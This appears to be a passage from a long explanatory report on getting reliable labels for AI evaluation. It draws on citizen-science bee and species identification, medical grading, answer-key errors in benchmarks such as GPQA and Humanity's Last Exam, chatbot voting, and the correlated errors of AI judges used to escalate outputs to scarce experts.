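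Dorner and colleagues also measured the savings on real tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the factor exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged a much weaker one, except that it slightly exceeded two for one stronger model when the judges gave probabilities. On MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot replies, it stayed below two. A crowd of naturalists could do better than these judges if it sees information that the system doesn't, such as the location, extra photographs or notes on the habitat.

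### Better sampling or a better correction?

The limit assumes uniform sampling, so dividing the items into groups may get around it. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) applies the correction separately in each group, with its own λ. This helps when the judge is much better at some kinds of item than others. An automatic judge may mark answers about the capital of France reliably but advice on cooking hamburgers poorly, much as a crowd may be reliable on mallards and poor on sedges. Dorner and colleagues also tried this approach and rarely saw a factor above two compared with ordinary stratified sampling.

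Grouping items before sampling may make the correction unnecessary. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on datasets where people had already judged every item. The researchers hid the human labels, revealed only those each method selected, and compared the method's estimate with the true answer. They sorted the items into ten groups by an automatic judge's score and sampled each group in proportion to its size. On three datasets of human preferences, sampling without these groups raised the mean squared error by 7% to 62%. With the groups, even the best possible linear correction removed only another 1% to 5% of the error.

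In the worked example, the builder could draw 360 of the 400 items from those where the crowd marked the system right and 40 from those where it marked the system wrong, then take a properly weighted average of the experts' marks. The margin would be 2.7 points, the same as with the best λ, because the sampling already uses the information in the crowd's marks.

Sending extra labels to the groups that looked most uncertain was much riskier. Across 19 question-answering systems, its effect ranged from a 49.5% cut in error to a 71.7% rise. In the worst case, the automatic judge rated the answers in its top group as almost certainly good, although people had accepted only 77% of them. The rule therefore cut that group from 25 human labels to five. A crowd can also agree on a wrong label, as when nearly everyone calls a fox cub a kit fox. A builder who moves experts towards disputed labels should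 therefore still have them check a good number of undisputed ones.

Liu and colleagues also tried using part of the budget for a pilot and dividing up the rest based on its results. A cautious version improved the estimates for 17 of the 19 systems, but its 95% confidence intervals contained the true answer only 88% to 94% of the time. More accurate scores for each system also didn't always make it easier to pick the best one. For a first audit, sampling in proportion to size is the safer choice.

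*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many expert labels a study needs. For the 86% system, reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,160 expert labels alone, or about 820 with the simple correction. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) shows how to use information from related tasks when each has only a handful of expert labels, as is usual with rare species. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses among several cheap judges with different prices and assigns expert labels to the items where the chosen judges leave the most uncertainty. Most methods assume that the builder fixes the sampling plan in advance. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected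 Human Feedback* (2026) extends them to rankings where earlier answers determine which pair of models people compare next.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

Experts can also make the crowd more efficient. BeeWatch, a British project run with the Bumblebee Conservation Trust, asked the public to photograph bumblebees and name them from a list of 22 species. It had two part-time experts to check the photographs, and once received 1,613 in 20 days. In *Crowdsourcing Without a Crowd*, Siddharthan, Lambin and colleagues (2016) designed a rule for collecting users' identifications one at a time and stopping when the answer is probable enough.

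Like Dawid and Skene's method, the rule uses a table of how often users gave each name to each species. With 22 species the table has only 484 cells, and BeeWatch had expert answers to fill them with. The rule starts from how common each species is and updates the odds after every vote:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this vote if the bee is that species ÷ chance of this vote if it isn't)

If a species makes up 10% of the photographs, the odds that a photograph shows it start at 1 to 9. If users give its name to 60% of the bees that belong to it and 5% of other bees, each vote for the species multiplies the odds by 12. The first vote brings them to 1.3 to 1, a probability of 57%, and the second to 16 to 1, or 94%. The rule stops once the odds pass 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

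Individual users were right only 59% of the time. Siddharthan and colleagues tested the rule on 387 photographs that an expert had identified to species, then on a set of 594 that included unidentifiable bumblebees and other insects.

| Rule | Votes per photograph | Accuracy, identifiable bumblebees | Accuracy, all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | About 11 | 88% | 76% |
| Stop at 90%, one table for all users | 2.6 (3.9 for all photographs) | 88% | 76% |
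| Stop at 90%, with a table for each user added | 3.2 (4.3 for all photographs) | 91% | 80% |

The best version used less than a third of the votes and was slightly more accurate than the majority vote. Its main weakness was rare species. It missed all six photographs of four of them, including two species that the majority vote got right every time. A rare species starts with low odds, and the experts have seen too few examples to fill its part of the table. Siddharthan and colleagues suggest that an expert check any photograph that even one user labels as a rare species.

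Experts labeled every photograph in the study, so the rule saves them time only after a lot of initial work. The rule also relies on independent votes, and BeeWatch showed users the other identifications only after they had given their own. *Lean Multiclass Crowdsourcing* (2018) reports even larger savings with a related method, which needed up to 5.4 times fewer votes. The method also estimates the risk that each label is wrong, so experts can check the riskiest labels first.

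### When the minority is right

No stopping rule helps much if most people have never heard of the right answer and the table doesn't show it. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way to detect some of these cases without an expert. Each person answers and predicts how others will answer, and the method chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

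One example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because the city is large and famous, and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect a large majority to say yes. More people say no than the crowd predicted, so "no", the correct answer, is the surprisingly popular one.

The same could happen with the green-veined white, a butterfly that iSpot users often called a small white. Suppose that 70% of people call a green-veined white in a photograph a small white and predict that 95% will agree. The other 30% identify it correctly and predict that 80% will call it a small white. The average prediction for the small white is 90.5%, well above the actual 70%, so the rule chooses the green-veined white.

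Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no questions about state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks, but none about species. It made 21.3% fewer errors than the majority. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a fairly even split.

The rule would be hard to use on a platform like iNaturalist. The panels in the study mostly had between 20 and 50 people, while an iNaturalist observation may have two. Users can also see earlier votes, so their predictions would reveal little. And if nobody in the group knows the right answer, there is no informed minority to find. But a builder who pays 30 people to label a small test set could add the second question cheaply and send experts the photographs where the popular and surprisingly popular answers differ.

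### Evidence from outside the photograph

All these corrections assume the experts are correct. The margin of 2.8 points in the worked example covers only chance variation in which items were sampled. If the experts are wrong on 3% of the items, the corrected score could be off by up to 3 more points, and a larger sample labelled by the same experts wouldn't remove the error. Siddharthan and colleagues asked two bumblebee experts to identify 47 BeeWatch photographs again, and they matched the official record on 85% and 87%. An expert who looks at the same photograph as the crowd may be misled by the same resemblance between species.

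DNA can expose such mistakes because it doesn't depend on what the animal looks like. In DNA barcoding, a laboratory reads a short standard stretch of an organism's DNA and looks for the closest match in a library of sequences from named specimens. For most animals, that stretch is part of a gene called COI. Barcoding can separate the three white-tailed bumblebees that nobody can reliably tell apart by eye.

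Barcoding needs a tissue sample, which someone has to collect when they take the photograph, so it suits a small set of new reference photographs but can't be used for most old ones. The barcode library can contain misidentified specimens, and some closely related species have the same barcode. In plants, the standard barcode regions often identify only the genus. Barcoding is therefore most useful for groups where the builder suspects that experts and the crowd make the same mistake, and where the library is known to be reliable.

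Other fields have their own outside evidence. Prelec and colleagues used photographs of skin lesions that doctors had biopsied, so they could tell when most dermatologists were wrong.

Such evidence can also reveal more than the photograph does. Suppose DNA shows that a bee is *Bombus magnus*, but the photograph can't rule out its two lookalikes. The species label is correct, but a system that gives it has probably guessed. The builder needs the DNA to identify the species, and an expert to judge how precisely anyone could identify the bee from the photograph.

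### Labels no finer than the evidence

BeeWatch treats the three white-tailed bumblebees as one species, so its list had 22 names, fewer than the number of bumblebee species in Britain. A test can group them the same way and accept any answer within the group.

BeeWatch's experts judged 21% of the submitted photographs too poor to identify to species, and the crowd was bad at recognising them. The best version of the stopping rule marked only 39% of them as unidentifiable and usually gave the others a species name. The table can capture the predictable ways users confuse similar species, but whether a picture is too blurred has little to do with the species. Experts are therefore particularly useful for deciding which photographs should have no species label.

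A builder shouldn't drop these photographs from an audit. If the experts can't name the species in 20 of the 400, the system could be right on all 20 or none of them, so its score is uncertain by 5 percentage points, even before sampling error. Leaving them out hides that uncertainty and limits the result to the clearer pictures. Scoring those 20 by genus and reporting them separately keeps them in the test without requiring the system to name species that the experts couldn't.

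## How have test builders in medicine and science labelled hard cases?

Test builders in medicine and science usually ask experts for the answers, but experts disagree about hard cases too. Some builders choose the label by vote, and others have the experts discuss the case until they agree. A few keep the disagreement and account for it in the score.

### Eye disease: a vote or a discussion

Diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, is a leading cause of vision loss. Doctors look for it in photographs of the back of the eye and grade it as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. The grade can depend on whether a single red dot is a microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel), which makes the disease mild, or a haemorrhage, which makes it moderate.

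In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists independently graded 1,958 photographs. When their grades differed, all three looked at the photograph again and discussed it until they agreed, and the agreed grade became the reference label. The researchers could then compare this label with the majority vote of the specialists' initial grades.

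The vote and the discussion produced the same grade for 94% of the 1,813 photographs clear enough to grade. That is close to iNaturalist's 95%, and the average is misleading in the same way, because most of the photographs showed healthy eyes.

| Grade after discussion | Photographs | Same grade by majority vote | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,478 | 1,469 | 99% |
| Mild | 125 | 62 | 50% |
| Moderate | 144 | 118 | 82% |
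| Severe | 50 | 36 | 72% |
| Proliferative | 16 | 15 | 94% |

The vote missed 25 of the 210 cases of moderate or worse disease (11.9%), and it had graded 22 of those 25 eyes as free of the disease. The specialists discussed only photographs on which they had differed, so in each of these cases at least one of them had given a different grade at first. A specialist who notices a faint dot that two colleagues missed is outvoted, but in a discussion they can point to it. If all three missed it, nobody raised it and the wrong label stayed.

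Discussion also helped with false alarms. Dust on a camera lens can look like a microaneurysm, and it leaves the same mark on many photographs, so it causes a consistent error that a model can learn.

Three less specialised ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and their majority vote caught 83.8% of the moderate or worse cases. The retina specialists individually caught between 74.4% and 82.1%, though they raised fewer false alarms. The majority vote of all six doctors caught 178 of the 210 cases, fewer than the 185 caught by the three specialists' majority.

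All these figures are based on the assumption that the discussion reached the right answers, which Krause and colleagues had no outside evidence to test. One specialist's first grades were much closer to the final labels than the other two's, but that person may have been either the best grader or the most persuasive one. The specialists found that the official definitions left grey areas, so they agreed on sharper ones. They said afterwards that they had been more precise than doctors usually are in practice. A doctor who used the official definitions could disagree with the labels without having overlooked anything.

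The choice of label changed how much progress the researchers saw in their model. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthier one. For moderate or worse disease, the new model's AUC was 0.986 against both the majority vote and the discussed labels. The old model's AUC was 0.952 against the majority vote and 0.942 against the discussed labels, so the vote had made the old model look slightly better than it was.

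Discussion takes a lot of specialists' time, so Krause and colleagues used it for only 3,737 photographs during development, which helped them choose between versions of the model. The roughly 1.6 million photographs they trained on had labels that took less time to produce.

iNaturalist's users discuss identifications too, but usually after seeing each other's names, so the platform has no such record of independent first answers.

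### Skin disease: scoring against several answers

When several dermatologists review the same photograph, each often lists more than one possible diagnosis, in order of likelihood. Test builders usually reduce these lists to one diagnosis. For a dataset with 419 skin conditions, the usual rule gave a diagnosis one point for each first place, half a point for each second place and a third of a point for each third place. The diagnosis with the most points became the label.

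*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which reducing experts' opinions to one label is dangerous. Six dermatologists listed possible diagnoses, and most included both haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a cancer that can kill. If diagnoses earn points for their place in each list, and tied diagnoses each get the full points for their place, haemangioma has 3.5 points and melanoma 3.3, so the label is haemangioma. Two AI models each gave three possible diagnoses. Both included haemangioma and would get full marks, but only one included melanoma.

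Stutz and colleagues score the models against the whole range of opinion instead:

1. Use the dermatologists' lists to generate many sets of probabilities for the conditions, all of them compatible with the lists. (The researchers generated 1,000 for each case.)
2. In each set, find the most probable condition and check whether the model named it.
3. Average the results.

The model that left out melanoma now scores 0.70, and the other scores 1. With a different statistical method for generating the probabilities, they score 0.52 and 0.99.

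The most probable diagnosis was significantly uncertain in at least a quarter of the cases. A model's accuracy over the whole test could vary by up to 4% depending on which of the generated probabilities the researchers used. When they also required the models to find the second and third most probable conditions, scores fell sharply and the ranking of the four models changed.

The method requires a number for how far to trust the dermatologists, and nobody knows the right one. If the number is very high, the method produces a single label again. The method also doesn't help when all six dermatologists make the same mistake, because their lists then look like strong evidence for the wrong condition.

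When iNaturalist's users are split between two species, the label can move up to the genus, which is still useful. Diagnoses rarely have a broader category that works as well. Stutz and colleagues tried grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk. This made the labels more certain on average, but many cases remained uncertain, because a growth that may be either harmless or a melanoma is just as hard to classify by risk.

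Scoring of this kind requires each expert's separate answer. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) set out to compare AI models with individual dermatologists on a public dataset. The researchers began with 318 cases that three dermatologists had all judged clear enough to grade. Because of how the dataset stored the diagnoses, they could tell which ones came from the same dermatologist in only 78 cases. Those cases had more diagnoses each than the rest, and the dermatologists were less confident about them. Pl@ntNet and iNaturalist avoid this problem by keeping every vote.

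### HealthBench: physicians who often disagree

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests chatbots on conversations about health. It scores replies against criteria written by physicians rather than against a single correct reply. A language model, GPT-4.1, provides the reference labels by judging whether a reply meets each criterion.

To test this grader, OpenAI collected 60,896 marks from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, a reply and one criterion. Most cases were marked by two physicians. Nobody resolved their disagreements, and OpenAI compared the grader with each physician separately.

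The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, according to Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Agreement on the other 77.5% sounds high, but the physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. Two people who marked that share at random would agree on

0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 65%

of cases, so the physicians did only moderately better than chance. OpenAI's own analysis put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%, and agreement between the grader and the physicians in the same range.

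OpenAI's main measure was macro F1, which weights "met" and "not met" equally, so a grader can't do well by always choosing the more common mark. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *MeditronFO* (2026) used the same physicians' marks to test a smaller grader, Gemma-4-31B, and reports 0.698 for that model and 0.672 for the physicians.

A grader can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other without having more medical knowledge. Suppose that 80% of physicians would mark a criterion as met. A grader that always gives the majority view would agree with a random physician 80% of the time, while two random physicians would agree with each other 68% of the time. The grader's score is good evidence that it has learned what physicians typically think, but these data can't show whether the typical physician is right about the reply.

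Scores also depend on the grader. *MeditronFO* used Gemma to score an OpenAI model that OpenAI had already scored with GPT-4.1. Gemma gave it 6.9 points more on the full test and 11.6 more on the hard part, but 6.4 fewer on the part that uses only criteria physicians had agreed on, so no fixed correction could make the two sets of scores comparable. The same caution applies to the newer HealthBench Professional, which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists with the original.

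Pl@ntNet gives more weight to better botanists, but it is unclear whether doing the same with physicians would help. Borgohain and Mariathas found that who the physician was explained only 2.4% of the variation in the marks, and that removing the votes of seven unusual physicians reduced disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Adjusting for strict and generous markers would therefore not resolve the disagreement. The physicians may still differ in skill, because the 2.4% measures how lenient they were on average, and a careless physician can be exactly as lenient as a careful one.

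Better questions might help more. The odds of physicians disagreeing were 2.55 times as high when the conversation left out information or used ambiguous wording. They disagreed no more than usual when the medicine was uncertain. A test builder can add missing facts, much as a naturalist can add the location to a photograph. However, missing information and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

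### GPQA: questions that outsiders get wrong

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions and supplied the answers. Other specialists in the same field then tried to answer them, as did skilled people from other fields, who had unrestricted web access and spent over half an hour on average. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the second group of specialists chose the writer's answer 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes. The people from other fields chose it 34% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

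GPQA Diamond, the subset that AI companies usually report, contains the 198 questions that both specialists answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. This is a much stricter check than two matching votes on iNaturalist, because the specialists had to choose an answer themselves instead of clicking "agree".

Suppose that 10% of the writers' answers are wrong, and that a specialist independently picks the writer's answer 74% of the time when it is right and 15% of the time when it is wrong. Then

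right answer and both match = 0.9 × 0.74² = 49.3%

wrong answer and both match = 0.1 × 0.15² = 0.2%

Only about one in 200 of the answers that GPQA Diamond's rule keeps is wrong, but the rule also discards 45% of the questions with a correct answer, the ones specialists find hardest. GPQA Diamond therefore tests knowledge that is rare among educated people but fairly well established among specialists. Researchers can't use the same rule to label a case that has to stay in the test, such as a patient's photograph.

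### The Virology Capabilities Test: answers that most experts miss

The Virology Capabilities Test covers how to fix problems in laboratory work with viruses. Its builders wanted to test practical knowledge that could also help someone misuse a virus. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions. Other experts scored 21.1% on the part that needs no images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new language model's results.

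Experts answering without help could not have produced such a set of labels by agreement. But the score understates how well people judge individual statements, because each question lists several and a person must mark all the true ones and none of the false ones. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 73% of the time gets the whole question right only 21% of the time.

Even so, each answer rests on the few people who wrote and reviewed the question. That may be reasonable, since a virologist who has spent ten years growing one virus knows things about it that other virologists don't. Similarly, only four or five people on iNaturalist can name Indo-Pacific corals. If other experts score low on a question, it may require rare knowledge or its answer may be wrong, and there is no way to tell which from the score alone.

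### Humanity's Last Exam: hard for models, hard to check

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025. Contributors from many fields submitted questions with answers and explanations, and a question went forward only if leading AI models failed it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) then describes two rounds of human review that followed. Reviewers did not have to fully verify an explanation if that would take more than five minutes. The final set has 2,500 questions.

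As with ImageNet-Hard, keeping only what models fail concentrates the errors. Suppose that 5% of the submitted answers are wrong. Models fail to give the recorded answer to 95% of those questions, since it is wrong, and to 15% of the others. Among the questions that go forward, the share with a wrong answer is

(0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.15) = 25%

So careful contributors can still produce an unreliable test if the people who come after the models have only a few minutes per question.

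FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam in July 2025. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*, reports that FutureHouse checked 321 text-only questions with its own research agent and independent specialists. Published research contradicted about 30% of the recorded answers and supported about 50%, and the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

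The organisers ran their own audits, in which a question's author could reply to objections. Experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rose to 25% under a rule closer to FutureHouse's. Much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% therefore seems to come from whether the author can reply. An author may know of a result that the reviewer missed, but also has a reason to defend the question. On iNaturalist, the observer gets one vote like everyone else and can only delay the consensus.

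*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible answer. It covered only questions that need several steps of reasoning, so the rate may differ for the rest.

The people who check the answers also disagree. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) covers 250 questions, from this exam and three other physics benchmarks, on which graders had rejected a model's answer. Physics PhD students decided whether the error was in the benchmark, the grading or the model's answer. When two students reviewed the same question, they agreed in 140 of 196 cases (71%). Another review settled the rest. The students could read a preliminary review written by an AI, so they might have agreed less often without it.

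Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through the whole exam and tried to repair what was wrong. The current release, as *ATLAS* (2026) describes it, has three parts:

| Part | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 668 | 27% |
| Revision | 1,143 | 46% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

A question can need repair for reasons other than a wrong answer, so the 46% is not an error rate. The last row may be more important, because it shows that more than a quarter of the questions still had no answer that the checkers would vouch for after a systematic effort. By comparison, the uncertain share in iNaturalist's audits was between 3% and 8%.

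The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, now uses it in its main index and lists the original exam and GPQA Diamond as legacy tests. In October 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2, using tools, scored 74.2% on the original exam. These scores come from different models and questions, so they don't show which version is harder.

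When the exam came out, the best score on the full set was 8%, so errors in the answer key hardly affected the verdict. They matter more now. If the disputed answers, which make up 15.4% of the key, are all wrong, a system that made no mistakes would score only about 85%, and Claude Fable 5.2 is within 11 points of that.

Models' failures can also guide checks on a finished test. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, ran 21 models on 380 multiple-choice questions. Its builders then sent reviewers from other groups in the consortium the 20 questions that the fewest models got right and 20 that every model got right. Including the easy questions is sensible because a model can make the same mistake as a question's author. But the reviewers all belonged to the project and may have known who wrote each question.

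### What carries over from species identification

Volunteer naturalists have three advantages that other labellers may lack. They see the same species again and again, so a platform can measure their skill. A specimen or a DNA sample can often settle a dispute. And many people become good at identification without making it their job.

| Kind of case | Does it recur? | What can settle a dispute? | Who else could label it? |
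|---|---|---|---|
| Common bird | Constantly | A specimen, DNA or a recording | Many skilled amateurs |
| Diabetic eye disease | Often | Eye scans, for some signs | Other eye doctors |
| Rare skin disease | Seldom | A biopsy, sometimes | A few specialists |
| Graduate-level science question | The topic does, the question doesn't | A calculation, an experiment or published results | Researchers in the field |
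| New research question | No | Perhaps nothing yet | Perhaps nobody |

Grading diabetic eye disease comes closest to species identification. Every clinic uses the same five grades, so Krause and colleagues could calculate how many cases each specialist missed. A test builder could weight those specialists by their record, or build the table that Dawid and Skene's method needs, which would have only 20 independent numbers per specialist.

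The builder has too few cases of a rare disease for that, and a doctor's record on common diseases is probably not a very good substitute. Borgohain and Mariathas cite long-standing research which found that a physician's performance on one case does not predict performance on the next. They also cite a study of 6,342 medical students that traced about 80% of the variation in errors to the individual question. The licensed newt surveyors' skill was just as specific.

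In Humanity's Last Exam, each question appears once and usually has one author. Its builders could still test reviewers on questions with known answers. This would weed out people who don't know the field, but it wouldn't show whether a reviewer who passes is right about a particular enzyme.

Outside evidence is also less decisive in medicine than DNA is for most animals. A biopsy adds information that a photograph doesn't have, but someone still has to interpret it. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) notes that examining tissue under a microscope, which doctors treat as the definitive test for many skin diseases, achieves only moderate agreement. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% agreement, and only 48% on borderline abnormal cells.

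Some scientific questions are easier to settle than species identifications. Anyone can check a calculation or run code, and a computer can check a formal proof, so a test builder may not need a vote. Laboratory questions fall in between, because an experiment could settle many of them but costs far more than asking another expert. For a question at the edge of research, the deciding experiment may not exist. Agreement then shows what specialists currently believe, and the accurate label may be "unknown".

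Skilled amateurs are the hardest thing to replace. Few people grade retinas as a hobby, and GPQA's outsiders, with general ability and a search engine, answered only 34% of questions correctly. A very large vote among them is unlikely to work. The right answer could win with 34% if the other votes were spread evenly over the three wrong options, but people who don't know a subject tend to choose the same tempting option. On every question in GPQA Diamond, most of the outsiders were wrong. Professionals in neighbouring specialties are a more promising crowd. Three ophthalmologists voting together caught more eye disease than any one retina specialist, but ophthalmologists are also busy and expensive.

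Termites, corals and many fungi also lack some of these advantages, so the label on an obscure species may be more like a rare diagnosis than like the label on a mallard.

### When voters can't check the answer

Popular-vote rankings of chatbots gather far more votes than any panel of experts could. In the best-known one, Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023, a user types a request and gets replies from two unnamed models. The user votes for the better reply and then learns which models wrote them. A formula turns the votes into ratings. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then

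chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

User voting involves no reference label. The user doesn't have to know the answer, show any skill or give a reason, and nobody reviews the vote. That is fine for many requests. People who ask for a friendlier email are the best judges of whether they got one, and people who ask for a small program can run it to see whether it works.

For a question about drug interactions or an unfamiliar proof, it can go badly wrong. Suppose that model A gives the correct reply and model B gives a more fluent one with a serious mistake. One voter in five can see the mistake and votes for A. Of the others, 65% prefer B's style. Model B then gets

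0.8 × 0.65 = 52%

of the votes and, on questions like this one, a rating about 14 points higher. More votes would only make the ranking more certain of B's lead. Weighting could correct this if the site knew which voters could judge the reply, but it has no equivalent of an identifier's record with a species. The requests differ, and most have no confirmed answer to check a vote against.

Agreement between voters doesn't show that they chose the right reply. Borgohain and Mariathas cite earlier work in which AI judges agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. If fluent writing sways both, they can agree on the wrong reply. Users of a chatbot ranking can declare a tie or skip the vote, much as someone unsure of a species can name only the genus, but they have no reason to do either if they don't notice the mistake.

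## How can scarce experts oversee AI in use?

A test builder can spend months labelling a few hundred photographs and then stop, but an organisation that uses an AI system gets new outputs every day and has to choose the few that an expert will see. A common method is escalation by disagreement, in which cheaper reviewers check every output and the expert sees only those they disagree on. When two reviewers answer the same question differently, at least one of them is usually wrong.

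### The errors that nobody disputes

Suppose two inexpensive reviewers, either people or AI models, check an AI system's decisions. Nobody would act on the decisions that both reject, so this example excludes them. Of the 10,000 that remain, 300 are wrong.

| Reviewers | Decisions | Wrong decisions | Errors found per 100 expert checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree | 500 | 200 | 40 |
| Both accept | 9,500 | 100 | About 1 |

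An expert who checks the 500 disputed decisions can correct two-thirds of all the errors. Checking a random 500 of the accepted decisions would find only about five errors (500 × 100 ÷ 9,500), which is a very poor use of the expert's time if the only aim is to correct mistakes.

As with a test set, experts who check only the disputed cases can't tell how many errors the accepted decisions contain. Finding five errors in a random 500 accepted decisions would put the total among all of them between about 30 and 220, with 95% confidence. A smaller sample can mislead, since if 1% of the accepted decisions were wrong, a random 100 would contain no errors about a third of the time.

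The five errors may also lead the expert to others. If three of them are the same fly under the same wrong name, the expert can pull up every accepted record with that name. Some expert time therefore has to go to agreed cases, although every 100 checks moved from disputed cases to agreed ones results in about 39 fewer corrections. How many checks to move depends on how much harm an unnoticed error does.

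*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) shows how easily people can mistake agreement for accuracy. The researchers planted errors in scientific papers, had AI systems review the papers, and used a panel of three AI judges to decide which errors the reviews had caught. The judges were unanimous on 93.5% of 4,084 rulings. An escalation pass reversed about 110 rulings, or 2.7% of the total. The paper accurately calls the process "highly self-consistent", but if just 3% of the unanimous rulings were wrong, that would be about 115 errors, more than the escalation pass corrected.

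### AI judges make the same mistakes

The size of the blind spot depends on how often the reviewers make the same mistake. Two 2025 studies found that language models share mistakes far more often than chance would predict. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would match more than 33% of the time. But the more accurate models matched each other more often, even when they came from different companies.

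Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. They adjusted for accuracy, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions anyway. Across 130 models, mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, and harder questions explained little of the trend. They also found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was right more often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

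Newer models show the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and estimated how many independent judges they were worth:

effective judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the formula gives 2.2. Adding more similar judges could never raise this above 2.6. Kohli also tried established ways of combining the votes, including Dawid and Skene's method and giving more accurate judges more weight. None recovered more than 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights. The best single judge did about as well as the vote or better.

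The nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 pairs of sentences, and their answer matched the majority of 100 human annotators on 290 of those, or 90.9%. If the models had erred independently, a unanimous answer would almost never have differed from the majority's. Kohli deliberately included many pairs that had divided the annotators, so some of the 29 misses may be cases where the models had a reasonable answer and the crowd preferred another.

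Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested stronger models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate at picking the better of two replies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies didn't help much, because errors were about as correlated between companies as between Google's own models. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of much weaker open models was only 0.07.

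For two reviewers with error rates q₁ and q₂, the share of yes-or-no decisions that both get wrong is

q₁ × q₂ + ρ × √(q₁(1 − q₁) × q₂(1 − q₂))

With accuracies and correlations like those that Hossain and colleagues measured, this is what an expert would face in every 10,000 decisions:

| Two reviewers | Disagreements sent to the expert | Errors that both make |
|---|---|---|
| Both 92% accurate, independent | 1,472 | 64 |
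| Both 92% accurate, correlation 0.56 | 648 | 476 |
| One 92% and one 66% accurate, correlation 0.07 | About 3,500 | About 360 |

When errors are correlated, the expert's queue is less than half as long, but there are seven times as many hidden errors. Pairing a strong model with a weak but different one exposes some of the hidden errors, but gives the expert five times as many disputes to settle.

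On the test where the three leading models did so well, their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, against 91.5% for a panel of 11 that mixed strong and weak models. On a harder test about safety, the larger panel did better, by 71.3% to 68.0%. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure shared errors and choose the voting rule before relying on a panel. Their own method for choosing a rule selected an ordinary majority vote on each of eight other datasets.

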